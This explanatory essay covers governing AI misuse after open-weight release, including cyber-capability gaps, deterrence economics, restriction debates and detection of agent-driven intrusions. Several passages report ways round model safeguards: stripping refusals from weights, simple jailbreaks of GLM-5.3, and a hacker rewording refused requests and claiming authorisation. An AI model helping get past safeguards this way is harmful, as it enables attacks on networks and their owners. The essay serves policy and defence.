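# Governing AI by detecting and punishing misuse once capable models are freely available

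## What releasing model weights removes and what it leaves

A use-focused regime for artificial intelligence is a set of laws and practices that leaves a capability available and acts on harmful uses of it. Somebody has to notice the misuse, find the person or organisation responsible, and stop or punish them. An acquisition control is a rule that tries to keep people from obtaining the capability at all, for instance by requiring a developer to keep its model private or vet its users. Acquisition controls become harder to apply once a developer publishes a capable model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

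### Weights, services and downloads

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model can use them to compute useful responses to text. The model's abilities depend on the weights, which are stored in a file that people can copy like any other, even when it is huge. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed.

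A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls. Users send it requests, either directly or from other software through an API, and receive only the answers. The model's weights, or parameters, never leave the company. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model without sending the developer anything. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers, so none of the test questions went through Z.ai's service.

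A developer that runs its own model can filter requests and answers, search its records for signs of abuse, ban customers, correct faults or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these controls fail after release. Filters are separate programs, so a user who has the weights can run the model without them. Monitoring and bans work only while requests pass through the developer's service. The paper compares two OpenAI models to show why patches and recall fail too. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

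Training builds refusals into the weights, so they remain when the weights are released. People who have the weights can then remove the refusals, leaving a model without safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, noted in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads of a model can still slow its spread, and that the developer can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But existing copies keep working. Casper and colleagues point out that an open model may be modified and redistributed several times in different countries, which makes it harder to decide who should be held responsible for a harm and to measure how many people use the model and for what.

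Z.ai itself accepts most of this. With the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI, it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines which say that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. If a published model turns out to carry unacceptable risk, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses", which means that people outside the company have to deal with it.

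Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, adapt a model to a neglected language, and build on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. Open weights also help people who defend computer networks.

### How long closed models stay ahead

What a release gives away depends on how capable the model is. In July 2026 the British institute published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. In the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

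Most of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in software, reverse-engineering programs or breaking cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words). At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

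The institute also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released, so the headline figure of 4 to 7 months understates DeepSeek's lag on this test.

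Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek. An attacker who can afford dozens of failed attempts may not need the best model, but low prices don't help if a model gets stuck at the same step on every run.

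UK AISI lists several limits to its results. The ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. There are few ranges, so the institute treats their results as weaker evidence than results from the narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. It did not buy access from the open models' developers, so real costs may differ from the advertised ones. The results cover only hacking. The institute declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

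CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 at hacking, and on par overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. CAISI's scores show that a lag in months can mislead, because models released a short time apart can differ greatly in ability when progress comes in jumps. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Mythos Preview, about two months older, scored 57.2%.

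Scores like these exaggerate the difference for a would-be attacker, though. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the publicly sold versions have them on. Without modification, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks whose wording showed no bad intent.

Open-weight models have since become more capable of cyberattacks. CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.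 On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, which the leading models did in about 20 of 41 cases. The security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 had solved some of the firm's long attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tried the model first. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered while using the companies' most capable hacking models, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

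Estimates of GLM-5.3 agree that it is a large step up for open models but disagree about how close it comes to the closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, likened it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks unaided. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two judgements are compatible if GLM-5.3 can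 do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well. It is still capable enough to matter. In a controlled test described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), it produced working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing.

The lag also depends on how it is measured. Across general abilities, Epoch AI found the best open models an average of four months behind since January 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while on the British narrow hacking tasks, the same model was five months behind. The lag is the preparation time defenders have between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones. It would be rash for them to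 count on more than about four months.

### The chain of misuse

After release, a person who does harm with an open-weight model still has to take several steps, some of which other people can see or interrupt. The table shows the stages from the first download to the penalty. An intermediary here is a company whose service the misuser needs.

| Link | What happens | Who can still see it or act |
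|---|---|---|
| Obtain | The misuser downloads the weights or opens an account with a firm that runs them | The site that hosts the files, or the firm; nobody if a copy changes hands privately |
| Adapt | The misuser alters the model, or picks up a copy that someone else has altered | The site that hosts altered copies; nobody if the work stays private |
| Run | The model works on the misuser's own machine, on rented chips or at a firm that sells its outputs | The firm that rents out the chips or sells the outputs; nobody on a private machine |
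| Act | The misuser enters a network, sends a message, posts an image or places an order | The target, and intermediaries such as platforms, suppliers and payment firms |
| Cause harm | Someone loses data, money, safety or reputation | The victim |
| Be noticed | Someone recognises the act as misuse | The victim, security companies, platforms, police |
| Be identified | Investigators establish who or what was responsible, to a stated standard of proof (attribution) | Police, and any intermediary that kept records |
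| Be penalised | The law imposes a cost, such as prison, a fine or a freeze on assets | Courts and governments |

With a closed model, the developer is involved in the first three links and can often watch the fourth, the act itself, because an AI agent that breaks into a network does so through requests to the developer's service. With an open model, the first three links can all happen in private, but the act cannot be entirely private because it has to reach a target. Release therefore means that a misuser may not come into contact with anyone else until the harm is being carried out, rather than while it is being prepared, which leaves less time to prevent it. How tolerable that is depends on the harm.

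The chances of success at the last three links also multiply. A misuser is punished only if someone notices the misuse, investigators then identify the culprit, and a court or government can then reach that person. If, for illustration, the chances of these steps are one half, one tenth and one half, one misuse in forty ends in a penalty. Raising the identification rate to one fifth would double that fraction, while doubling the length of prison sentences would not change it. A regime can also succeed without punishing anybody, by cutting off an account or a server while the misuse is under way.

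Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Large models are difficult to alter, but this does not protect against misuse by the least skilled users, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Unskilled users would still need the hardware to run it.

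### Rented copies

Kimi K3 is far too large to run on a home computer. At one byte per parameter, the format CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Compressed to half that size, they would still need 1.4 terabytes. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse through self-run copies of the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Most other people who want to use such a model have to rent it from an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to the outputs.

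Many people use GLM-5.2 through hosted services instead of running their own copies. Dataconomy listed Z.ai's API, the US company Cloudflare's Workers AI service and more than 20 coding tools as ways to reach the model. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.2 ranked among the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace with more than 400 models. OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, so its ranking doesn't measure what share of users run their own copies.

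An inference provider has much the same powers over its customers as the developer of a closed model. Requests pass through its machines from customers who have accounts and usually pay, so it can filter requests, keep records and ban users. GLM-5.3 came with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, the reporters Baptista and Chen wrote, but critics told them that such layers are harder to enforce once others can download the model. This applies to providers as well as private users. A provider can run the model without switching the screening on, unless the law or a contract requires it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with the company, TechInformed reported, though purely internal use is exempt.

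Built-in refusals also matter more on a rented copy, because the customer cannot reach the weights to remove them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques. That is a reason for a provider that relies on the model's own refusals to add filters, though it hardly matters to someone with a private copy, who can remove the refusals anyway.

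CAISI ran downloaded weights on rented chips, an arrangement between renting a model and owning the hardware. The cloud company then knows who pays for the machines but does not ordinarily read what passes through them. A misuser who wants to avoid being known to a cloud company can buy the chips or use a smaller, weaker model that runs at home.

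## Which harms can be left to detection and punishment

Someone misusing a private copy of a model may go undetected until the harm is under way. For some harms, that is early enough to act. A bank can refund a fraudulent card payment weeks later, but nobody can undo an epidemic. A government therefore has to judge for each kind of harm whether detecting and punishing misuse is enough.

### Five questions to ask about a harm

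Police mostly look for people who have committed crimes, and seldom try to stop everyone else from being able to commit them. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that someone who intervenes later knows more about what a person is doing. A question about how best to break into a network could come from a criminal or a security professional, and the model's developer often lacks the context to tell which. Anderljung and Hazell think the case for restricting a capability is strongest where later measures don't work well enough, the possible harm is large, and a restriction would block little legitimate use.

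Five questions help to judge whether later measures will work well enough:

1. Can anyone undo the harm or compensate for it?
2. Does someone notice it early enough to limit it?
3. Does the misuser have to take steps that other people can observe?
4. Can police or courts reach the offender?
5. Would the prospect of a penalty put the offender off?

The table gives rough answers for a typical case of five harms.

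| Harm | Reversible? | Noticed in time? | Observable steps | Offender within reach? | Penalty deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Often, by refund | Usually, once money is missing | Messages, payments | Sometimes | Often, since the motive is money |
| Intrusion | Systems yes, stolen data no | Sometimes | Traffic into the target's network | Often not | Some criminals; rarely state hackers |
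| Sexual images | No, because copies persist | Only once the image circulates | Posting, but not making | Often, if the victim knows the offender | Often |
| Political deception | Rarely before the vote | The message yes, the deceit perhaps not | Posting, advertising | Not if abroad | Depends on what is at stake |
| Biological attack | No | No | Buying materials and equipment | Perhaps, but too late | Not someone willing to die |

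Fraud suits a use-focused regime best. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. Anderljung and Hazell point out that this gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security, so the law reduces fraud without anyone having to find the fraudster. Some schemes also require people to be physically present. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, mentions a 48-month prison sentence for the organiser of a scheme that sent fraudulent text messages from equipment driven around London. Restricting the model would be a poor substitute because a message written to trick a particular person can look much like an ordinary marketing email.

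Whether intrusion can be left to detection and punishment depends largely on the target. A company with good backups can restore its files, though it can't retrieve data that thieves have copied. An attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people before any investigation starts. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. These measures limit the damage even when no court can reach the attacker. They matter more because, as the paper notes, terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than governments do.

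Someone can make a sexual image of another person at home, and nobody else need know until it circulates. By then the victim may never find every copy. Punishment is still more likely to work here than against a foreign hacker, because an offender who is a classmate or colleague is subject to the same police as the victim and has a reputation to lose. Restriction makes sense for software such as DeepNude, which removed the clothes from people in photographs and had almost no legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell would prefer that such tools not exist. General image models are harder to restrict, because a filter that blocks sexual words may also reject a request for a picture of someone swimming breaststroke, while a violent scene can get through if it is described as "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid".

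Political deception needs an audience, so other people can see it. But a false announcement about when or where to vote does its damage by polling day, and a conviction a year later doesn't restore the lost votes. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, but they treat this as a remedy for extreme cases. Free-speech protections also limit what the law can punish.

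Biological attacks are poorly suited to detection and punishment by almost every criterion. Their one favourable feature is that an attacker needs physical materials and equipment. An experiment on chemical weapons shows why this matters. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that steers away from toxic molecules, and set it to seek them instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than known nerve agents. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so withholding one company's model would not have prevented a repeat. Anderljung and Hazell expect more from requiring chemical synthesis firms to screen orders, which is also the idea behind checks on DNA orders. Such screening is an acquisition control, but it applies to materials rather than to AI. It also has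 limits. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon warns in reply to Chan that biological laboratories, like computers, lack the large and distinctive footprint that makes traditional weapons easier to control.

How much each answer matters depends on the harm, so it would be a mistake to add them up like points. For an attack that could cause mass death, by far the most important question is whether an observable step comes early enough for someone to stop the attack. When a card number is stolen, a refund can make up for the victim's loss even if the offender escapes.

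### What a penalty costs the offender

Economists have a standard way of working out whether a penalty would deter someone. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view criminals have the same basic motives as everybody else, but face different costs and benefits. For the misuse of AI, the expected penalty is:

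*P(detected) × P(identified if detected) × P(penalised if identified) × size of penalty*

Suppose, for illustration, that victims or security firms detect half of all attempts at some crime, investigators identify the offender in a fifth of the detected cases, and courts penalise a tenth of those identified. The overall chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. A $500,000 penalty therefore costs the offender an average of $5,000 per attempt. If each attempt brings in $20,000, the crime is still profitable. The table shows how the result changes when the authorities improve one factor at a time.

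| Change | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $5,000 |
| Detect every attempt | 2% | $10,000 |
| Identify the offender in every detected case | 5% | $25,000 |
| Penalise half of identified offenders | 5% | $25,000 |
| Double the penalty to $1 million | 1% | $10,000 |

Perfect detection would not be enough here, because the probability of detection is already the highest of the figures and can only double. Identifying every offender would be enough, but nobody can do that. Extradition agreements, for instance, could conceivably raise the last figure from a tenth to a half, which would bring the expected penalty above the gain. Real figures will differ from crime to crime, but authorities usually gain most by raising the lowest probability, provided they can do so at a reasonable cost.

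Repeat offenders are more likely to be penalized at least once. If each of 90 attempts carries an independent 1% chance of a penalty, the chance of at least one penalty is about 60% (1 − 0.99^90). But the offender may have collected up to $1.8 million over those attempts, so a single $500,000 penalty makes little difference unless the court also takes the earlier proceeds or prison prevents further crimes.

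The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the one-in-ten chance of a penalty after identification reflects where offenders live: a tenth live in countries that will prosecute or extradite them, and the rest in countries that won't. After 90 attempts each, courts will have penalised almost every offender in the first group and none in the second. An offender's overall chance of at least one penalty is then about 10%, instead of the 60% that independent attempts would give, even though the average risk per attempt is still 1%.

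Dependence can also work against the offender. Uren describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He had edited his résumé on the server he launched the attacks from, so when analysts at OALABS Research received a copy of his files, they learned his full name and that he lived in Addis Ababa. That one careless act linked him to the whole series of attacks. Someone who runs many attacks through the same software and server takes this risk each time, however well each attack goes.

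### Why the chance of getting caught matters more than the sentence

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Real offenders don't seem to respond that way. Becker noted that people with judicial experience thought the probability mattered more, although none of the prominent theories he knew explained why. Under expected-utility theory, people who dislike risk should respond more to the size of the penalty and people who enjoy risk should respond more to its probability, so the theory alone can't show which matters more.

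Later research supports the judges. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in 2013. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his review by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin relies on five studies that he finds convincing. One was a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave them a powerful incentive to pay.

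Longer sentences had weaker effects. California's "three strikes" law imposes 25 years or more for a third serious offence. Offenders with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar offenders with one, but the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the value of the crimes avoided. In Richmond, Virginia, much harsher sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, crime did not fall noticeably when offenders turned 18 and faced adult courts. A national survey suggests that this is not because young people don't know the law. Young men thought their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood, but the crimes they reported committing showed no convincing change.

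Nagin concludes from these results that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, if any. He also narrows the old principle of certainty to the certainty of apprehension, which he thinks matters most, partly because a person can lose friends, standing and income after an arrest, whatever the court later decides. He adds that certainty works only if something unpleasant follows. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, likewise ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers find hard to measure. People would generally rather pay a fine later, but someone facing prison might reasonably prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

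These findings should apply quite well to someone who makes sexual images of a colleague, because an arrest would be humiliating. They are a weaker guide to hackers abroad, because Nagin's evidence comes from people whom the local police could arrest, and a hacker named by a foreign prosecutor may lose nothing at home. Even so, the evidence gives legislators little reason to start with longer sentences for crimes committed with AI. Funding investigators, or agreeing to let police in one country arrest suspects wanted in another, is likely to deter more people.

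### Withholding the capability or policing its use

Almost everyone in this debate wants to restrict some things but not everything. They disagree mainly about how long a restriction can stay effective and what its drawbacks are.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the most ambitious proposal, which is to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights against theft and building in safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that this gets harder over time. Governments can monitor whoever has the most powerful model of the day, since training it takes enormous computing resources. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached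 it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in 2026 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, fear a similar escalation. They argue that because open models trail closed ones by only months, a government serious about restriction would have to license models and control what researchers publish. They recall that US authorities once treated encryption software as a controlled export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later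 lifted most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target. Their best precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because an AI agent can carry out an intrusion as well as find flaws, and a small hospital may have nobody to run the defensive version.

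Uren goes furthest and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He cites as part of his evidence the hacker in Addis Ababa, who used two closed models and got past their safeguards by saying he had permission to test the networks. The models flagged only ten of his requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks a model small enough to run locally, such as Qwen 3.6, would now serve the hacker just as well.

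The case is good evidence that refusals fail when criminal and legitimate work look alike, but weaker evidence that access control is useless, because the man's requests passed through two companies that could have kept records and closed his accounts. They could do neither if he ran a local copy of Qwen. The future Uren describes, in which everybody has a model as capable as Mythos on their desk, is also some way off. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), running that model takes at least 217 gigabytes, far more than a normal home computer can hold in memory.

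Supporters of restriction, such as Anderljung and Hazell, argue that it is worth reducing the number of people capable of causing a disaster even if a few get round the restrictions. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers, in which a developer opens a model further only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They identify the lack of a common standard as the main obstacle to their plan, because one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. Licence terms don't solve the problem, since people can ignore them.

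Governments had not set such a standard by August 2026. The White House had a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. China's rules focused on political content and social stability. Any tiers for open models therefore depended on their developers.

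Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the legitimate value it destroys. Their test multiplies three ratios: the total harm from misuse to the total value of legitimate use, the share of misuse the restriction catches to the share of legitimate use it catches, and the share of harm it removes from the misuse it catches to the share of value it removes from the legitimate use it catches. If the product is above one, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

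Suppose that the harm from a capability equals a tenth of its value, and that a filter blocks 60% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses. The ratio of harm prevented to value lost is 0.1 × 60/3, or 2, so the filter is worthwhile. If it blocked 15% of legitimate uses, the ratio would be 0.4, and the filter would do more damage than good. Releasing the weights lowers the ratio, because misusers have a reason to remove the filter and most honest users don't bother. If the filter then stopped only 6% of misuses but still 3% of legitimate uses, the ratio would be 0.2. The same filter can therefore be worthwhile on a company's own service but not on a downloaded copy.

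Supporters of adapting society to AI, rather than restricting it, admit that their approach has a weakness, which is that it depends on someone doing the adapting. Bernardi and colleagues divide the work into making misuse harder or less attractive, reducing the harm when it happens anyway, and limiting the consequences. They put criminal penalties in the first category, because the threat of punishment has to deter people before they act. But they note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US government is poor at the ordinary legislation, funding and coordination that their approach requires. They think this is one reason restrictions look attractive, since the president can impose them alone and the burden falls on AI companies.

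Toner's position holds up best because she treats restriction as a way to gain time. She doesn't object to developers keeping a new capability private for a while, only to the hope of keeping it private forever. The value of a delay then depends on what defenders can do before it ends.

### Is four to seven months long enough?

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. During the delay, the company sold access through its own service but let only vetted security partners use the most sensitive features for developing attacks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said it was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Cornelißen reports that the weights appeared on the model-sharing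 site Hugging Face on 28 August. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, was available for download by 27 August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

A two-week delay before releasing the weights lengthens a lag of four to seven months by about a tenth at most. It gives a company time to test its safeguards and warn the maintainers of important software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, Axios reported, and published a list of those its models had found, which eWeek counted as 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. If all of these had been new on the day of the announcement, maintainers would have had to fix 174 a day to finish before the weights came out. Even then, the fixes would have protected only the organisations that installed them.

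Copies of *GLM-5.3* spread quickly after its weights were released. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. One person or automated system can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users. The page also listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory than the original.

Four to seven months is a more useful period. A well-run company can fix known flaws, tighten access to its systems and test its backups in that time. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies often can't, because they have few security staff and depend on equipment that is slow to replace. Some of Toner's suggestions for biology, such as building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly, would probably take years. A lag in hacking also doesn't show how long governments have to prepare for biological misuse.

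Defenders also have to keep preparing, because AI models keep getting better at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the British institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks become 1.8 to 2.8 times as long during a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models. The next two models that the institute reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. Defenders who can use the newest closed models may therefore have considerably better tools than attackers with open ones. Organisations without access to the closed models have the same limited time to prepare, but without those tools.

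Toner suggests gaining more time by delaying wide release and by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. Forecasting can fail, as it did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai writes on the model's page that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours each, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

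The page also says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a team with enough computing power and similar training methods could in principle have made much the same improvements to its own copy without waiting for Z.ai's release. Toner had listed this possibility among the things that could defeat her strategy. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

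## Detecting intrusions run by AI agents

When the preparation time runs out, defenders have to catch attacks as they happen. Even if the attacker's model runs on private hardware, the intrusion has to reach someone else's computers, which keep records. Defenders can see which addresses connect, what they request, how often they try to sign in and what they do if they get in. They can't see the model, its instructions or the person who wrote them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call this position "blind and passive", because the defender sees only the effects of the agent's actions and can't query its model.

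### What an agent's traffic looks like

In an AI agent, the model chooses a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next command. A conventional scanning program can send requests as fast as an agent, but it works through a fixed list regardless of the responses. A human intruder adapts to the responses but has to read them first. An agent can adapt faster, so it may correct and resend a failed request within seconds.

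*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an FBI public notice of 5 December, lists three signs, all of which fit this description: fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of passwords or keys that the attacker has just found. (The FBI uses "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI.) The table adds two other kinds of evidence and gives an innocent or misleading explanation for each.

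| Sign | What the defender may see | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Bursts of requests, or new accounts seconds apart | Backup and monitoring programs are fast too |
| Retries | A failed request returns in a corrected form | Ordinary software also retries |
| New credentials | Someone uses a key minutes after it became possible to find it | Administrators test new keys |
| Tool fingerprints | A tool's name appears in file names or in the label its software sends | Attackers can change the label, and hired testers use the same tools |
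| Decoys | Someone contacts a fake server that no employee needs | Some agents recognise decoys and avoid them |

The FBI found that traffic from ARTEX, the tool behind many of the autumn's attacks, sometimes carried labels such as "artex-auth-pentest". Defenders can easily use these labels to spot an intrusion, but attackers may change them after their initial reconnaissance, and some add words like "authorized" so that the traffic resembles a security test. A label is therefore a useful lead when it appears, but its absence is very weak evidence that ARTEX wasn't used.

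### Early malware that called open models

Malware was using open models before ARTEX became known. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, a program that hackers had emailed to government bodies. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. Most malware contains the commands it will run, but LAMEHUG got them by sending written prompts to an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, running on Hugging Face. It then ran those commands to gather documents and information about the computer.

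This design gave defenders another way to notice the attack. Few office computers need to contact a model host, so the connection itself was suspicious. The program also had to contain its prompts, which analysts could read once they had a copy of the program.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, a kind of malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write scripts that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and not on a victim's computer. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their prototype. The episode is evidence that such a program can work, but not that criminals were using one. It's also a reason to check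 where a sample came from before counting it as an attack.

ARTEX's framework and its calls to the model both run on the attacker's side, so neither has to touch the victim's machine. Defenders therefore lose the sign that exposed LAMEHUG.

### ARTEX

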